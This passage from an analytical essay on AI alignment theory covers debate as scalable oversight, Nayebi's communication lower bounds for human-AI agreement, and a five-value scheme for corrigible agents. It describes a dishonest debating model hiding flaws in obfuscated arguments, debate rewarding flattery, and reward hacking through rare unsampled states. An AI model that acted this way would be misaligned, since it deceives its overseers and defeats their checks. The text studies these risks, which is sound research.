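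During training, the debating models predict human opinions from what they have already learned, and people judge only the disputed steps. Once the system is in use, nobody judges the debates, and people trust model A's output unless model B objects.

Debate therefore saves human judgements, but only under several assumptions:

- The models can predict people's judgements accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that this may credit AI systems with too much ability.
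- A person with enough time could check the whole argument step by step. Debate makes this check cheaper, but it doesn't cover arguments that no person could check.
- The judge's answers have no systematic error. Nayebi criticises the need for a correct and unbiased judge, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.
- The honest model can find the mistake. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest model hides a flaw so well that finding it would take the honest model far too long.

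The noisy protocol allows for random disagreement among judges, but not for a bias toward flattery. If judges consistently prefer a flattering step, debate will reward it.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single model and no opponent. This is difficult because the classic theorems about how a weak checker can verify a powerful model's work no longer hold when that work depends on a black box, such as human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used competing models to get around this problem.

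Debate helps most when a difficult judgement about an outcome depends on a long chain of easier ones, and less when people disagree about the values involved. Even if two debating models established exactly how a transplant policy would affect every group of patients, people would still have to decide how much each group's survival matters.

### How much communication agreement takes

Each method above reduces the number of answers needed under particular assumptions. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, looks for a minimum that applies to all methods. The setting is deliberately favourable because the $N$ participants, both people and AI systems, are perfectly rational, want to agree and have unlimited computing power. Each of $M$ objectives, such as honesty and privacy, gives every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1. The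 participants exchange messages until, for each objective, any two of them expect values within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with probability greater than $1-\delta$.

In the worst case, according to Nayebi, this takes on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. The proof in the 2025 version of the paper gives each participant a private random number and makes the objective depend on the sum. Suppose there are only two participants. If one sends too few bits about her number, the other can't estimate the sum closely enough. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, she has to send only a few bits, but with $M$ unrelated objectives she has to do this $M$ times.

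The factor $N^2$ is less convincing. Nayebi's 2025 proof adds up the bits that each pair of participants needs, although one message can serve many pairs. For example, 100 participants form 4,950 pairs, but if 99 of them send their numbers to the last one, who then sends everyone the total, they all agree after 198 messages. In this example, the amount of communication grows roughly in proportion to the number of participants, not its square.

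The factor $M$ matters more for value learning. With one person, one AI system and 1,000 objectives, the bound is only a few thousand bits, which someone could supply in several thousand comparisons. The bound becomes impractically large if there are exponentially many objectives, such as a separate one for each of a billion outcomes. Nayebi calls the general lesson a "No-Free-Lunch" principle and concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable. That conclusion follows only if human values consist of that many unrelated objectives. The theorem doesn't show that they do, so it can't replace the third premise of the argument from scarcity.

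The bound applies to value learning only if we treat the person's preferences as part of the unknown state. In the part of the paper about agents with limited computing power, every participant can already work out the value of any given state, and they disagree because they have different information about which state they are in.

Nayebi proves a larger bound for a narrower class of methods. Let $D$ be the number of possible states and $\nu$ the distance between two participants' initial beliefs (the sum of the differences between the probabilities they give to each state). The minimum is then on the order of

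$$M N^2 \left[D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\right]$$

bits. This applies if the participants first find a shared set of beliefs by a particular procedure, if each bit changes the probabilities by only a limited factor, and if their initial knowledge has a certain structure. Nothing requires a person and an AI system to proceed in this way, so other methods may need less.

According to the formula, a pretrained model could remove most of the work of learning a person's preferences if its beliefs start very close to that person's. With $2^{30}$ states and a distance of 0.01 between the two sets of beliefs, the term $D\nu$ is about 10.7 million, ignoring constants. With a distance of one in a million, it is about 1,100. As the number of states grows, the distance must shrink to keep this term small.

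Agreement is also possible in this setting, and Nayebi gives a method in which the number of messages grows in proportion to $D$. For participants with limited computing power, the guaranteed upper limit on the time needed can grow exponentially with $D$. In one example with two participants and very loose requirements, the limit is a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. A limit this high is useless in practice, but it applies to only one method, and agreement may take fewer steps.

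A related lower bound applies when participants learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If their beliefs differ only about an event with a probability of one in a million, they need about a million samples to notice. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, where a system gets a high score in a way that people didn't intend, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. This goes further than the proof, which shows that some rare disagreements will escape any limited sample. Those disagreements become dangerous if optimisation leads the system to the rare states where they occur. Nayebi advises using the limited number of questions on the situations where a mistake would do the most harm, instead of trying to cover everything equally. This seems sensible, and it doesn't depend on reward hacking being inevitable.

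Nayebi also recommends keeping the number of objectives small. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes five for a corrigible system, meaning one that lets people correct it or switch it off. In order of priority, they are to defer to people, keep the off switch available to them, tell the truth, have little impact on the world and do the task. No amount of success at the task can make up for a loss on a higher objective.

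Using only five objectives avoids the problems of a large $M$, and people who disagree about much else might accept them. But a short list doesn't reduce the number of states. A system that can act in a billion situations still has to determine what counts as "little impact" in each. People also have to agree on the objectives' order of priority. For example, someone may want a system to put preventing a disaster ahead of keeping its impact low.

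There seems to be no direct reply to Nayebi's bounds so far, but other work suggests that agreement may be the wrong thing to measure. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies participants who share information so that someone can choose a good action. In some of these problems, a few bits are enough to choose well, but the standard procedure for reaching agreement can take arbitrarily many. So a decision isn't necessarily hard just because the agreement procedure takes a lot of communication. Nayebi's framework can partly account for this, because an objective can be whether an action is the best one.

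*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) derives a different minimum amount of communication, which grows with the gap in capacity between the AI system and the person. If the system can distinguish many more situations than the person can, conveying them would take more communication. The paper can't yet give this minimum in bits for any real system, because nobody knows how to count the situations that a person or a language model effectively distinguishes.
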